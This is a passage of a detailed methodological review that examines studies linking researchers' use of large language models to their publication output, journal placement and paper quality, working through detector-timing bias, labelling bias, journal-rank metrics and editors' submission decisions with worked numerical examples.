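In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but dispute its importance. They first argue that a placebo can match the real result even if AI has a large effect. Suppose AI triples an author's output from 0.2 papers a month to 0.6. If 20% of papers are flagged at random, the author has a 4% chance of receiving a flag in any month before the rise and an 11% chance in any month after it begins. The first random flag will therefore tend to come after the rise begins, and the placebo will pick up some of AI's real effect.

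There is some evidence of this overlap. Authors whom the detector classed as AI users were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo "adopters" as expected by chance. They were still over-represented when Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors with similar output in 2020 and 2021.

I find the general argument convincing, but the overlap is weaker evidence. Authors with similar records can later differ widely in output. If a new grant made one of them more productive in 2023, both the detector and the random flag would have had more papers to mark. The overlap therefore shows only that the placebos could contain part of a real effect.

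The argument also can't explain the rise in the 2020–2022 placebo, since ChatGPT had not come out yet. The coefficient of 0.11 shows that the dating rule creates a bias in real publication data, but not how large the bias is after ChatGPT's release, because the detector flagged fewer papers in the earlier period.

The random-flag coefficients are higher than the simple formula predicts. At 20%, the formula gives 0.22 and the placebo gives 0.31. Either the placebo is picking up some of AI's real effect, as the reply suggests, or papers arrive in bursts. Adding random flags to papers from 2020 to 2022 would help separate these explanations, because AI could not be responsible if the coefficient at 20% were still 0.31.

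### A placebo with the same flag rate

Because the bias depends on how many papers get flagged, a fair placebo has to flag as many as the detector does. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore compared their detector with random flags at the same rate:

| Detector's threshold | Share of papers flagged | Detector's coefficient minus the placebo's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of sentences | 14.7% | 0.119 | 0.068 to 0.169 |
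| 50% of sentences | 5.4% | 0.183 | 0.121 to 0.244 |

These excesses correspond to about 13% and 20% more output. The excess is larger at the strict threshold, where a flag is better evidence of AI use, which is consistent with a real link between AI use and output. If the placebo estimate includes some of AI's effect, the true excess would be even larger.

But a random flag may understate the bias in another way, because it affects everyone's papers at the same rate, whereas AI use is probably concentrated among certain authors. Suppose half of authors have 29.4% of their papers flagged and the other half have none. The overall rate is still 14.7%, as in the first row, but all the authors who count as users come from the half with the higher rate. Their output would appear to rise by 42%, compared with 17% if flags were spread evenly. That difference alone would produce an excess of 0.19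 even if AI had no effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues ran a second version that reduces this concern. They used all months before adoption as the baseline, rather than only the last one. This included months in 2022, when no paper could be flagged and output was therefore not artificially low. They also adjusted the random flag so it produced the same jump in the adoption month as the detector. The excess was 0.10 at the lower threshold and 0.13 at the higher one.

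The reply describes the bias as "small relative to the measured association". This claim seems doubtful at the threshold used in the original study. If the detector's coefficient was about 0.36, as in both the original and the replication, an excess of 0.119 over the placebo means the placebo reproduced about two-thirds of it. Even the simple formula, which ignores bursts, gives a bias of 0.16 at a flag rate of 14.7%. The claim is more plausible at the strict threshold, where the formula gives a bias of only 0.06 and the original coefficient was 0.201.

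### Four designs that avoid the quiet month

Kusumegi and colleagues also re-estimated the relationship in four ways that should give zero if it comes only from the timing bias. They repeated each estimate on data from before ChatGPT.

| Design | Result after ChatGPT | Result before ChatGPT | Main problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find users in 2023, then compare their output in 2024 and 2022 | +17.3% or +25.1% | −0.9% or 0.0% | No comparison group |
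| Keep later adopters in the comparison group | +7% (coefficient 0.068) | Close to zero | Users may differ from others |
| Relate output to AI use in the previous quarter | Positive | Negative, not significant | A productive spell may bring both AI use and more papers |
| Flag the same number of papers, but with high or low AI scores | 15.3% gap between the two | Zero or negative | Authors of high-scoring papers may differ |

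The first design identifies AI users in one period and measures their output in others. Kusumegi and colleagues identified authors with a flagged paper in 2023, then compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Their output rose by 17.3% with the usual threshold for flagging and 25.1% with the strict one. A month of low output before the first flag can't affect this result, because the design places no restriction on flagged papers in either half-year.

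However, anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 would also count as an effect of AI. The reply treats this as a necessary consequence of avoiding the bias, but it may not be. Authors with no flagged paper in 2023 could serve as a comparison group, provided they stay in it even if the detector flags their papers in 2024. The comparison would then remove general growth in preprints without reintroducing the bias.

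A related concern is that productive years tend to follow one another. Someone who won a grant in 2023 would have had more papers for the detector to flag that year, and would probably still be publishing more in 2024. The same exercise on older data gave almost no change, which suggests this effect is usually small. But those data cover 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic may have disrupted normal patterns.

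The second design seems the most persuasive to me. For each month, Kusumegi and colleagues matched authors whose first flagged paper appeared that month with authors who posted the same number of papers that month but had never had one flagged. If papers were flagged at random, two authors who each posted two papers would be equally likely to become the "user". Both would have had quiet months beforehand and would return to normal afterwards.

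This works only because the comparison authors stay in the study after their own first flagged paper. Removing them at that point, as the usual estimators for staggered adoption do, would again make their output in the remaining months artificially low. But keeping them means that any benefit they get from AI raises the comparison group's output and makes the estimated effect smaller.

The pooled coefficient was 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.083). The interval corresponds to a rise of 5% to 9%, far below the published figure for arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound on the association. AI's causal effect could still be smaller, because scientists who start using AI might have been about to publish more anyway.

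The third design relates an author's output in one quarter to the AI scores of their papers in the previous quarter, without using an adoption date. It controls for lasting differences between authors and for changes that affect everyone. The coefficients were positive for all three measures of AI use: 0.103 for the average score, and 0.031 and 0.071 for the shares of papers above the two thresholds. The placebo coefficients were imprecise, but their p-values imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude the real estimates.

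Using the previous quarter's papers ensures that a busy quarter can't directly raise its own measure of AI use, but it doesn't show whether the AI use came before the work on the later papers. A researcher who is about to finish several projects might use AI on the first and post the others three months later, and the regression would link the AI use to papers that were already under way. The coefficients also can't be compared with the 36.2%, because they measure changes in how heavily an author uses AI rather than the effect of starting to use it.

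For the fourth design, Kusumegi and colleagues flagged a fixed share of papers each month, choosing those with the highest AI scores, the lowest, or a random set. If only the number of flags mattered, all three would give the same result. When they flagged just 0.2% of papers, the high-scoring set gave the largest rise and the low-scoring set the smallest, with a difference of 15.3% between them. The three sets became more alike as the share increased. This is good evidence that the AI scores contain information about output, but it comes mainly from the most obvious cases of AI writing. It is weaker evidence about the lightly edited papers that make up much of the original sample.

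All four designs therefore leave the older problem of who chooses to use AI unsolved. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they now defend the "existence and direction" of the association rather than a particular number. I think the reply supports that claim, because the timing bias can't explain positive results in designs that avoid it, and the placebo tests from before ChatGPT make other technical explanations less likely. But the new estimates, where they are comparable, range from about 7% to 25%, and the original 36.2% is too high to use as an estimate of how much AI raises output.

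Renault and colleagues have also published their criticism in PNAS, with a stronger conclusion. In the abstract, posted by RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay, they list "inverted treatment" as an additional placebo and conclude that first-detection timing "alone creates spurious evidence of productivity gains". They were more explicit about the limits of the argument in the May 2026 version, where they wrote that they were not claiming AI has no effect and had not tried to work out how much of the estimate was causal. They do not appear to have responded to the four alternative designs.

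### The same problem without adoption dates

Filimonovic and colleagues avoid the quiet-month problem by dating everyone's adoption to ChatGPT's release. But they still identify AI users by the marker words in an author's later papers, so prolific authors have more chances to be labeled as users. They acknowledge that this could inflate their estimate. They add that the same problem affects other studies that use the same period's papers both to infer AI use and to measure output, including Kusumegi and colleagues' study and Hao and colleagues' study of AI as a research method.

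An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Up to 2022, 1,000 authors have identical records and none has used a marker word. After that, half publish one paper and half publish five, for reasons unrelated to AI. Each paper has a 15% chance of containing a marker word, and one such paper is enough for its author to count as a user. An author with one paper therefore has a 15% chance of being labelled a user, compared with 56% for an author with five, since 1 − 0.85^5 = 0.56.

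| | All authors | Labelled as users | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with one later paper | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| Authors with five later papers | 500 | 278 | 222 |
| Average later papers per author | 3.00 | 4.15 | 2.37 |

The labelled users average 75% more papers than the others, even though AI has no effect. Matching on earlier output can't remove this difference, because everyone's earlier output was the same.

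The 75% figure is close to the published 72% by coincidence. It illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the study's bias, which depends on how much authors' later output varies and how often they used marker words before.

The second of these matters a lot. Suppose every author had used marker words in a fifth of their earlier papers, and is labelled only if the share is higher afterwards. An author with one later paper still needs only one marked paper to be labelled, but an author with five now needs two. Their chances of being labelled become 15% and 16%, and the spurious difference falls from 75% to about 4%. The matched authors in the study averaged fewer than three papers in total from 2019 to 2022, so many of them may have had no marker words in their earlier titles and abstracts. The first version of the example would fit those authors better.

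The same arithmetic could explain why the estimate fell from 72% to 59% when Filimonovic and colleagues dropped users with the smallest increases in marker words. One marker word makes up a smaller share of the text in five abstracts than in one. Many of the users with small increases may therefore be prolific authors who used a marker word once. Removing them would lower the labelled group's average output, and so the estimate.

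### Why the bias could grow each year

Regression to the mean couldn't easily explain why the estimated effect grew from 19% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The labelling rule could explain some of that growth. Marker words became more common each year, so publishing a lot in 2025 raised an author's chance of being labelled more than publishing a lot in 2023 did. The labelled group would then include an unusually large number of people who happened to have a productive 2025.

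Suppose every author publishes either one paper or three each year, with equal probability, and that one year's output says nothing about the next. No one used marker words before 2023, and AI has no effect on output. If the chance that a paper contains a marker word rises from 5% to 10% to 20%, the labelled users' lead grows as well:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a marker word in each paper | 5% | 10% | 20% |
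| Labelled users' lead in output | 5% | 11% | 24% |

A reader could easily mistake this for scientists getting better at using AI. The percentages only illustrate the mechanism, and they would be different if productive years tended to follow one another or if some authors had used marker words before 2023.

This bias makes the estimated effect larger, while hidden AI users in the comparison group make it smaller. Both can be present at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Even accurate evidence of AI use gives a biased comparison if the chance of finding it depends on how much someone publishes.

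Researchers could test for the bias by repeating the matched study with words unrelated to AI whose frequency rose by a similar amount over some earlier period. They would label authors in the same way and see whether the "users" published more. Any large difference would have to come from the method or from whatever made those words popular.

They could also draw one paper per author from the same year and check only that paper for signs of AI. Someone with ten papers would then be no more likely to be labelled a user than someone with one. But a single abstract often shows no sign of AI even when its author uses AI regularly, so more users would end up in the comparison group.

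Filimonovic and colleagues include neither test in their robustness checks. Their check on solo papers comes closest, because it labels authors based on only a small part of their work, and it gives the lowest estimate for 2025, 52%. But authors with more solo papers still have more chances to use a marker word, and those papers still count towards their output.

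## Journal rank as a measure of research quality

Even with accurate labels and a perfect comparison group, the 1% rise in average journal rank would measure only where papers were published. It is evidence about research quality only if journals sort good papers from weak ones, and still do so in the same way once scientists write with AI.

### The impact factor and SJR

The best-known journal score is the impact factor, which the data company Clarivate calculates every year. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula for 2025:

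Impact factor = citations in 2025 to items the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of articles and reviews it published in those two years

A journal that published ten articles in 2023 and 2024 and received ten citations to them in 2025 has an impact factor of 1.0. If two of those citations come from retracted papers, Clarivate excludes them and the score drops to 0.8. The impact factor divides citations by articles, and it includes citations to letters and editorials but doesn't count letters and editorials as articles.

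The impact factor gives every citation it counts the same weight. *The SJR indicator* (González-Pereira, Guerrero-Bote and Moya-Anegón, 2009) proposed an alternative, SCImago Journal Rank (SJR), which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. A journal's prestige in turn depends on which journals cite it, so SJR has to be calculated iteratively.

Guerrero-Bote and Moya-Anegón (2012), in *A further step forward in measuring journals' scientific prestige*, describe the revised version, which Scopus had adopted by the time of *Evaluating Journal Quality* (2016), a review of such scores. Every journal starts with an equal share of prestige. In each round it passes prestige to the journals it has cited, with more going to those it cites often and those on closely related subjects. About 90% of all prestige moves through citations, and nearly all the rest goes to journals in proportion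 to how many papers they publish. At the end,

SJR = journal's share of all prestige ÷ journal's share of all papers

A journal with 0.2% of the prestige and 0.1% of the papers has an SJR score of 2, twice the average. SJR and the impact factor are strongly correlated, but González-Pereira and colleagues found that many journals rank quite differently on the two.

Filimonovic and colleagues used SJR throughout, although the abstract of their paper's first version referred to "journal impact factors". They used each journal's 2019 score for all years, so a later rise in a journal's citations doesn't raise the placement scores of the people who publish in it.

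The matched authors' reported average placement in 2022 was about 3.9, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of SJR. The average SJR across all papers is 1 by construction, so this would mean that people who publish less than one article a year typically do so in journals with almost four times the average prestige. The figures may instead be some other score, such as average citations per article. A change of units alone would not alter the percentage effects, but a different score would rank some journals differently.

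### How well a journal's score predicts a paper's quality

A few articles attract most of a journal's citations. If nine of a journal's ten articles receive one citation each and the tenth receives 41, the average is five, which describes none of them. In the 1990s, Per Seglen made this objection to the impact factor. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a 2013 statement against judging researchers by where they publish, repeated it. Other critics point out that a group's average needn't apply to every member, since the best class in a district can include a child who is weak at maths.

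These arguments concern citations, but this report is about quality. The largest comparison of journal citation rates with expert judgement is *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022). It uses the provisional star ratings that at least two specialists gave to each of 96,031 articles in the UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, and measures how well those ratings agreed with the journal's average citation rate, adjusted for field and year.

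The correlation was positive in all 27 broad fields but ranged only from 0.11 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement between the two rankings. The highest correlation in a narrower field was 0.54, for infectious diseases. Economics, one of the fields in the matched study, was near the top of the range for university subjects, at about 0.5. Thelwall and colleagues used logarithms to keep one very highly cited article from dominating a journal's average. They expect the scores that Scopus and Clarivate publish to correlate somewhat less strongly.

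Even these modest correlations may be too high, because the assessors knew where each article had appeared. They were told to ignore the journal, but it may have influenced some of them anyway. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023), a study of how far journals can account for universities' ratings, mentions long-standing rumours that panels consulted lists of "4*" journals. If assessors gave an article an extra star because of its journal, the correlation partly measures their respect for the journal. On the other hand, random disagreement between assessors about the same article makes the correlation too low.

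The ratings also combine originality, significance and rigour. A journal that selects for surprising results might publish papers that are more original but no more rigorous, and they would still get higher ratings. So the positive correlations don't show whether papers in high-ranking journals are more reliable. FORRT's *Journal Impact Factor™*, a glossary entry from a network that promotes reproducible research, states flatly that impact factors "are not associated with the content quality or the peer review process". It cites a 2013 review by Björn Brembs, Katherine Button and Marcus Munafò of the unintended consequences of journal rank. The entry's claim is stronger than the British ratings support if it refers to quality in general, but is compatible with them if it refers only to rigour.

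Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, defend journal scores against the objection that citations are skewed. They imagine 200 articles, half of high value and half of low value, split equally between two journals. Journal A has 80 of the high-value articles and journal B has 20. Nobody can observe value directly, so an evaluator has to guess each article's value from either its citations or its journal.

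| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| High-value articles | 80 | 20 |
| Highly cited articles, if citations match value 90% of the time | 74 | 26 |
| Highly cited articles, if citations match value 70% of the time | 62 | 38 |

An evaluator who picks every article in journal A finds 80 of the 100 good ones. Picking the 100 highly cited articles finds 90 in Waltman and Traag's case but only 70 in a second case. Citations are skewed within both journals in both cases. Which guide is better depends on whether referees sort articles more accurately than later citations do, and Waltman and Traag's simulations confirm that the journal can be better. The two authors stress that their argument also covers SJR. They want critics to stop treating skewness as decisive, but they do not recommend either score.

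The logic is sound, but the example assumes that journals sort articles unusually well. An 80–20 split amounts to a correlation of 0.6 between journal and value, which is higher than Thelwall and colleagues found in any field. At a correlation of 0.3, the split would be 65–35, and choosing by journal would be right only 65% of the time. Choosing by journal may still be the best guess available for articles from 2023 to 2025, because they haven't had time to collect many citations.

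Poor accuracy for single papers also matters less in a study of 107,418 authors. If referees' mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out in a large group, and Thelwall and colleagues consider journal citation rates reasonable evidence when an evaluator needs only an overall figure for many articles. Averaging doesn't help if AI changes the kinds of mistakes referees make. The articles Thelwall and colleagues studied date from 2014 to 2018, before ChatGPT was released. In *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025) warn that AI-written text may change what the standard measures of science mean, and question whether papers from before and after generative AI arrived can be compared.

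### What happened to journal placement

Here are the matched study's main estimates of how AI users' placement changed relative to the comparison group's:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average journal rank | +0.25% (not significant) | +1% | +1% |
| Highest-ranked journal of the year | +2.2% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| Lowest-ranked journal of the year | −1.8% | −2.3% | −3.3% |
| Papers in top-5% journals | +19% | +42% | +81% |
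| Papers in other journals | +19% | +42% | +71% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 2025 average runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. A 1% gain is 0.04 points of journal rank, on an average of 3.9. The standard deviation of authors' placements is roughly 2.7 in the largest field group, so the gain is about 1.5% of a standard deviation. If journal rank and quality have a correlation of 0.3, and the same relationship holds for changes over time, the implied gain in quality is less than 0.5% of a standard deviation, which is too small for anyone reading the papers to notice.

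Most of the 81% rise in top-5% papers follows from the rise in output. Suppose AI users would have published 100 papers without AI, ten of them in top-5% journals. With AI, they publish about 18 in those journals and 154 elsewhere, so the share in top journals rises from 10% to 10.5%. Even that small increase could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the 81% estimate runs from about 69% to 93% and includes the 71% rise in other journals.

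The results also differed between groups. By 2025, placement had risen by 2.3% for users in countries linguistically distant from English, while the estimate for native English-speaking countries was slightly negative and not significant. Placement rose by 3.4% in writing-intensive subfields, but not in coding-intensive ones, where output grew most. It rose by about 1.5% for senior researchers and showed no clear change for early-career researchers. Results for men and women did not differ significantly.

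The language result could mean that referees used to mark down good research for poor English. AI would then have removed an unfair penalty and brought journal placement closer to the quality of the research, without improving the research itself. But journal rank would rise in the same way if fluent prose now persuaded referees to accept weaker work.

Changing the labels or the comparison group alters the estimate for average placement considerably:

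| Change to the study | Average journal rank, 2025 |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | +1% |
| Drop the controls for co-authors and solo papers | +1.4% |
| Label authors from solo papers only | −4.6% (not significant) |
| Also require more varied vocabulary | +2.2% |
| Give later papers more weight in the label | +0.5% to +0.8% (not significant at the 5% level) |
| Keep markers that grew by 100% or more | +2.6% |
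| Keep markers that grew by 300% or more | +2.3% |
| Drop the 5% or 10% of users with the smallest increase in markers | +1.1% |
| Drop comparison authors linked to users before ChatGPT | +1.9% |
| Drop comparison authors linked to users at any time | +4.5% |
| Remove the limits on differences in yearly records | +0.8% |

Estimates using the solo-paper labels, which are the least likely to reflect a co-author's writing, are not significant in any of the three years. But the 2025 confidence interval runs from a 10% fall to a 1.6% rise, so the result neither contradicts nor supports the main estimate. Filimonovic and colleagues call the improvement in average placement the least robust of their findings. That seems right, and "no clear change" is probably a better summary than "+1%".

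Average rank can also rise without better placement within any field. In the matched sample, psychologists' placements averaged 4.4 in 2022, compared with 3.7 in the social sciences other than economics and psychology. If AI helped users move one paper in twenty from a typical journal in those other social sciences to a typical psychology journal, their average would rise by about 0.9%, nearly the whole estimate. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a shift in topics from better placement of comparable work. A shift in topics would distort the comparison only if users changed topics more than the comparison group did.

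### Why more papers spread out the best and worst

Publishing more papers raises a scientist's best placement and lowers their worst, even if nothing about the papers changes. So the rise in users' best placements and the fall in their worst don't by themselves show that AI lets people write both stronger and weaker papers.

Assume that each paper's journal rank is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For someone who publishes n papers in a year,

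Expected best = n ÷ (n + 1)

Expected worst = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

| Papers in the year | Expected best | Expected worst | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

When an author goes from two papers to three, their expected best placement rises from 0.67 to 0.75 and their expected worst falls from 0.33 to 0.25, while the expected average stays the same. Statisticians call these best and worst values order statistics. The spread widens whenever someone publishes more, whether because of a new grant or for any other reason. It also widens if the people the researchers label tend to be those who happened to have a productive few years.

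Filimonovic and colleagues recognise this problem and repeat the analysis while holding the number of papers constant:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average journal rank | +0.3% (not significant) | +1.0% | +1.1% |
| Highest-ranked journal | +1.4% | +2.5% | +2.8% |
| Lowest-ranked journal | −1.0% | −0.6% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |

Most of the fall in the worst placements and nearly half of the rise in the best disappear. Filimonovic and colleagues argue that the remaining 2.8% rise is more than additional papers would explain, and that users may be putting the time they save into their most promising projects. This is plausible, and it would matter for careers, since hiring committees often give most weight to a candidate's strongest work.

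The adjustment is rough, though. It assumes that each extra paper raises the best placement by the same percentage, about 4.7%. In the random example, a second paper raises it by 33%, a third by 12.5% and a fourth by 7%. If the assumption is wrong, the control can remove too little or too much of the mechanical effect. A better check would compare users and non-users who published the same number of papers in a year. That comparison would still be imperfect, because AI changes the number of papers, just as it may change the controls for co-authors and solo papers.

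### Years without a paper

An author who publishes nothing in a year has no journal placement for that year. Filimonovic and colleagues fill the gap by carrying forward the author's last value. If someone published in a journal with a score of 4 in 2022 and nothing in 2023, their 2023 placement is also 4. The first version of their paper instead used the author's average from 2017 to 2021.

Authors often publish nothing in a given year. The matched authors averaged 0.64 papers in 2022. If paper counts followed a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of a year with no papers would be e^(−0.64), or 53%. Real publications tend to cluster, which would make empty years even more common. Yet the placement analysis has 751,926 observations, exactly seven for each of the 107,418 authors, so roughly half of the 2022 values must be copies of earlier ones.

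Copying can hide a real change. Suppose AI has no effect on the placement of papers that appear in 2023, but raises it by 5% in 2024 and by 10% in 2025. Suppose also that each user has a 50% chance of publishing in each of these years, and that the sample includes only those who published at least once in the three years, as the labelling rule requires.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
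| True effect on new papers | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Users with a new paper that year | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Effect in the filled-in data | 0% | 2.9% | 7.1% |

In 2025, 57% of users have a new paper with the full 10% gain. Another 29% last published in 2024 and show a 5% gain, and the other 14% last published in 2023 and show no gain. The average gain is 7.1%. For the same reason, a fall in placement would look smaller than it was.

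Carrying values forward can also create a false difference between the groups. AI users publish more often, so their placements are more up to date. If everyone's new papers appeared in journals ranked 5% higher than their previous ones, perhaps because careers had advanced, and 67% of users but only 47% of the comparison group published that year, users would seem to gain one percentage point, as much as the published estimate. The actual bias is probably smaller, since matched users' average placement rose only from 3.84 to 3.90 between 2019 and 2022, but even a minor bias could account for much of a 1% effect.

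The copied values also make the flat pre-trend in placement weaker evidence that the two groups were on the same path, because a series that repeats its previous value about half the time will be stable either way.

Leaving out years in which a scientist published nothing would avoid the copied values, but the results would then cover only scientists who published in a given year, and AI may affect who those scientists are. Researchers could report results with and without those years. If the results were similar, the missing years would be less of a concern.

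### What a ranking cannot detect

SJR is relative by design. Guerrero-Bote and Moya-Anegón divide a fixed total of prestige among all journals, so the average across papers is 1 every year, however good or bad the papers are. Using 2019 scores fixes each journal's position but not the standard a paper has to meet to get in, so the measure is still relative.

Journal space is limited, so a paper's placement also depends on the quality of the papers it competes with. Suppose 100 papers compete for 20 places in a leading journal. If AI improves every paper by the same amount, their order doesn't change and the same 20 get in. The same 20 would also get in if AI made every paper worse by the same amount, so journal rank wouldn't reflect a general improvement or decline in quality.

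Comparing users with non-users can detect a change that affects only one group, but, as with paper counts, it adds the non-users' losses to the users' gains. If AI improves only the users' papers, those papers might win 12 of the 20 places. If the non-users then adopt AI too, the split returns to ten each and the estimated effect vanishes, even though every paper is better than it was at the start. Filimonovic and colleagues similarly warn that the relative advantages they measure may shrink or disappear as AI-assisted writing spreads and reviewers adjust their standards.

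A leading journal may publish about the same number of papers each year, while an online journal with no page limit can publish more. Many extra papers could therefore lower the average standard of published papers without lowering the standard at leading journals.

Referees may also sort papers less accurately if, as Kusumegi and colleagues argue, clear prose is becoming a less reliable sign of quality. In Waltman and Traag's example, journal A accepted 80 high-value articles and 20 low-value ones. If polished text makes the two kinds harder to tell apart, it might accept 60 and 40 instead. Researchers who published there would get the same credit because the journal's score would not change, but the score would be a much poorer guide to the value of each article. Filimonovic and colleagues write that, because they held the scores constant, an upward shift "reflects acceptance at more selective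 outlets". This follows only if those outlets were as selective in 2025 as in 2019.

There is little direct evidence on whether polished writing affects a paper's chance of acceptance. Filimonovic and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues found that preprints written with ChatGPT's help attracted more views and downloads but were not significantly more likely to do well in journal placement. This is evidence against a large effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of 1%.

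### The case for journal rank

Despite these faults, researchers can still use average journal rank to test the fear that AI users are producing large numbers of poor papers. Each article in the matched study passed peer review at some journal. If the additional articles were much worse than the ones the same people would have published anyway, many should have ended up in lower-ranking journals.

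It is easy to work out what that would look like. Take an author who would have published in journals with an average score of 4 and now publishes 72% more papers. If the extra papers all went to journals with a score of 2, the new average would be

(1 × 4 + 0.72 × 2) ÷ 1.72 = 3.16

That is a fall of 21%. Copied values and hidden AI users in the comparison group would make the measured fall smaller, but even if they reduced it by three-quarters, it would still be about 5%. The main estimate is a rise of 1%, and its confidence interval excludes any fall. The number of papers also grew about as fast in top-5% journals as elsewhere, which would be unlikely if most of the extra papers were good enough only for undemanding journals.

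Editors and referees also had no stake in the authors' productivity, and most were judging the papers for reasons unrelated to a study of AI. Polished prose could hide a collapse in quality only if it led editors and referees at journals of every rank to overrate papers by about the same amount.

Average rank is therefore some evidence that AI users' papers did not become much worse than other people's, at least in ways that referees can see. The evidence is weaker with the solo-paper labels, because a fall of up to 10% remains possible. It is weakest for faults that referees seldom catch, such as a coding error in a regression, because a paper with that error can appear in the same journal as one without it.

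## Evidence on quality that does not rest on journal rank

Journal placement describes only accepted papers. Preprint archives and journals' submission records also include rejected papers, so they show more of what scientists produce with AI.

### Complex prose and referees' verdicts

Kusumegi and colleagues used preprints to test whether complex writing still goes with good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

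Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

A lower score means harder text. If the average word in an abstract grows from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables, the score drops by about 17 points, regardless of the abstract's topic. Kusumegi and colleagues approximated quality by checking whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

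AI-assisted preprints had more complex writing than the others in all three archives. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal when they measured syllables per word, the use of "-ing" clauses and promotional language.

A preprint posted in spring 2024 had only weeks to get published, so it may be unpublished only because it is recent. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting and the field. They also repeated the test on 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that publishes its referee reports even for rejected papers, and found the same reversal in the referees' scores.

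Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's authors, takes this as a sign of falling quality. In the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), he says evaluators now face lower-quality articles "that look really good on the outside".

The reversal is good evidence that complex prose has stopped being a sign of careful work, but it doesn't show that AI made any research worse. Suppose half of all papers are strong and get accepted, half are weak and get rejected, and AI doesn't change either share. Without AI, 60% of strong papers and 40% of weak ones have complex prose, because careful authors write that way. With AI, strong papers mostly get light edits, while chatbots write whole passages of weak ones, so complex prose now appears in 40% of strong papers and 60% of weak ones.

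| | Accepted, if the prose is plain | Accepted, if the prose is complex | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers without AI | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Papers with AI | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The relationship between complexity and acceptance has reversed, although the research is exactly as good as before. To learn whether AI lowered quality, a researcher would have to compare overall acceptance rates and know how the same authors' papers would have fared without AI. Referees may also give sound research lower scores because they dislike wordy AI prose.

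### What one journal's editors saw

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared those acceptance rates at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. They ran the detector Pangram on the abstracts of all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and linked each submission to the editors' decisions. A desk rejection is a rejection by an editor without consulting referees. The best outcome for a new submission is usually an invitation to revise and resubmit.

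| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did as well as those with little or none. Editors desk-rejected 62% of papers that scored above 30% and 43% of those that scored below it. The contrast in the last column is slightly too large, because heavily AI-written papers tend to be newer and more of them seem to be awaiting a decision. If the undecided papers do as well as the ones already decided, the 3.2% would rise to about 4.7%, still far below the rate for papers with little AI.

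Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that editors were responding to weaknesses in the research itself, because AI-written papers fared worse even after they adjusted for readability. A fully AI-written abstract was associated with a desk-rejection rate about 27 percentage points higher. The gap shrank to 19 points after they also accounted for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries, whose papers editors rejected more often whether or not the teams used AI.

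The gap was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, so much of it probably reflects who uses AI heavily rather than what AI does to a given person's work. The comparison depends on authors who submitted more than once, so it may have been too imprecise to detect a modest effect. Editors may also have recognised chatbot prose and judged those papers more harshly. The researchers think this unlikely, though many editors had seen a lot of chatbot prose by 2025.

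The distinction makes little practical difference to the journal. Submissions rose by 42% from January 2022–November 2023 to January 2024–November 2025, and AI-assisted papers account for nearly all the growth. If AI lets people who write weak papers submit more of them, the average submission gets worse even if no individual author's papers do. This is compatible with the flat journal placement in the matched study of social scientists, because that study counted only manuscripts that a journal had accepted.

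One editor describes a far larger change. The Chinese news report *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (李, 2026) says that James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who edits two journals, reported a roughly ninefold rise in submissions and called more than 90% of them AI-generated junk. This is one person's impression, and the figures from *Organization Science* are a better guide to the size of the change.

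Gartenberg and colleagues treat a low Flesch score as a sign of bad writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a sign of complexity, which was associated with success in human-written preprints. At *Organization Science*, abstracts that were easier to read were slightly less likely to be desk-rejected. The Flesch score can't serve as a general measure of quality because a low score predicts success in one setting and failure in another.

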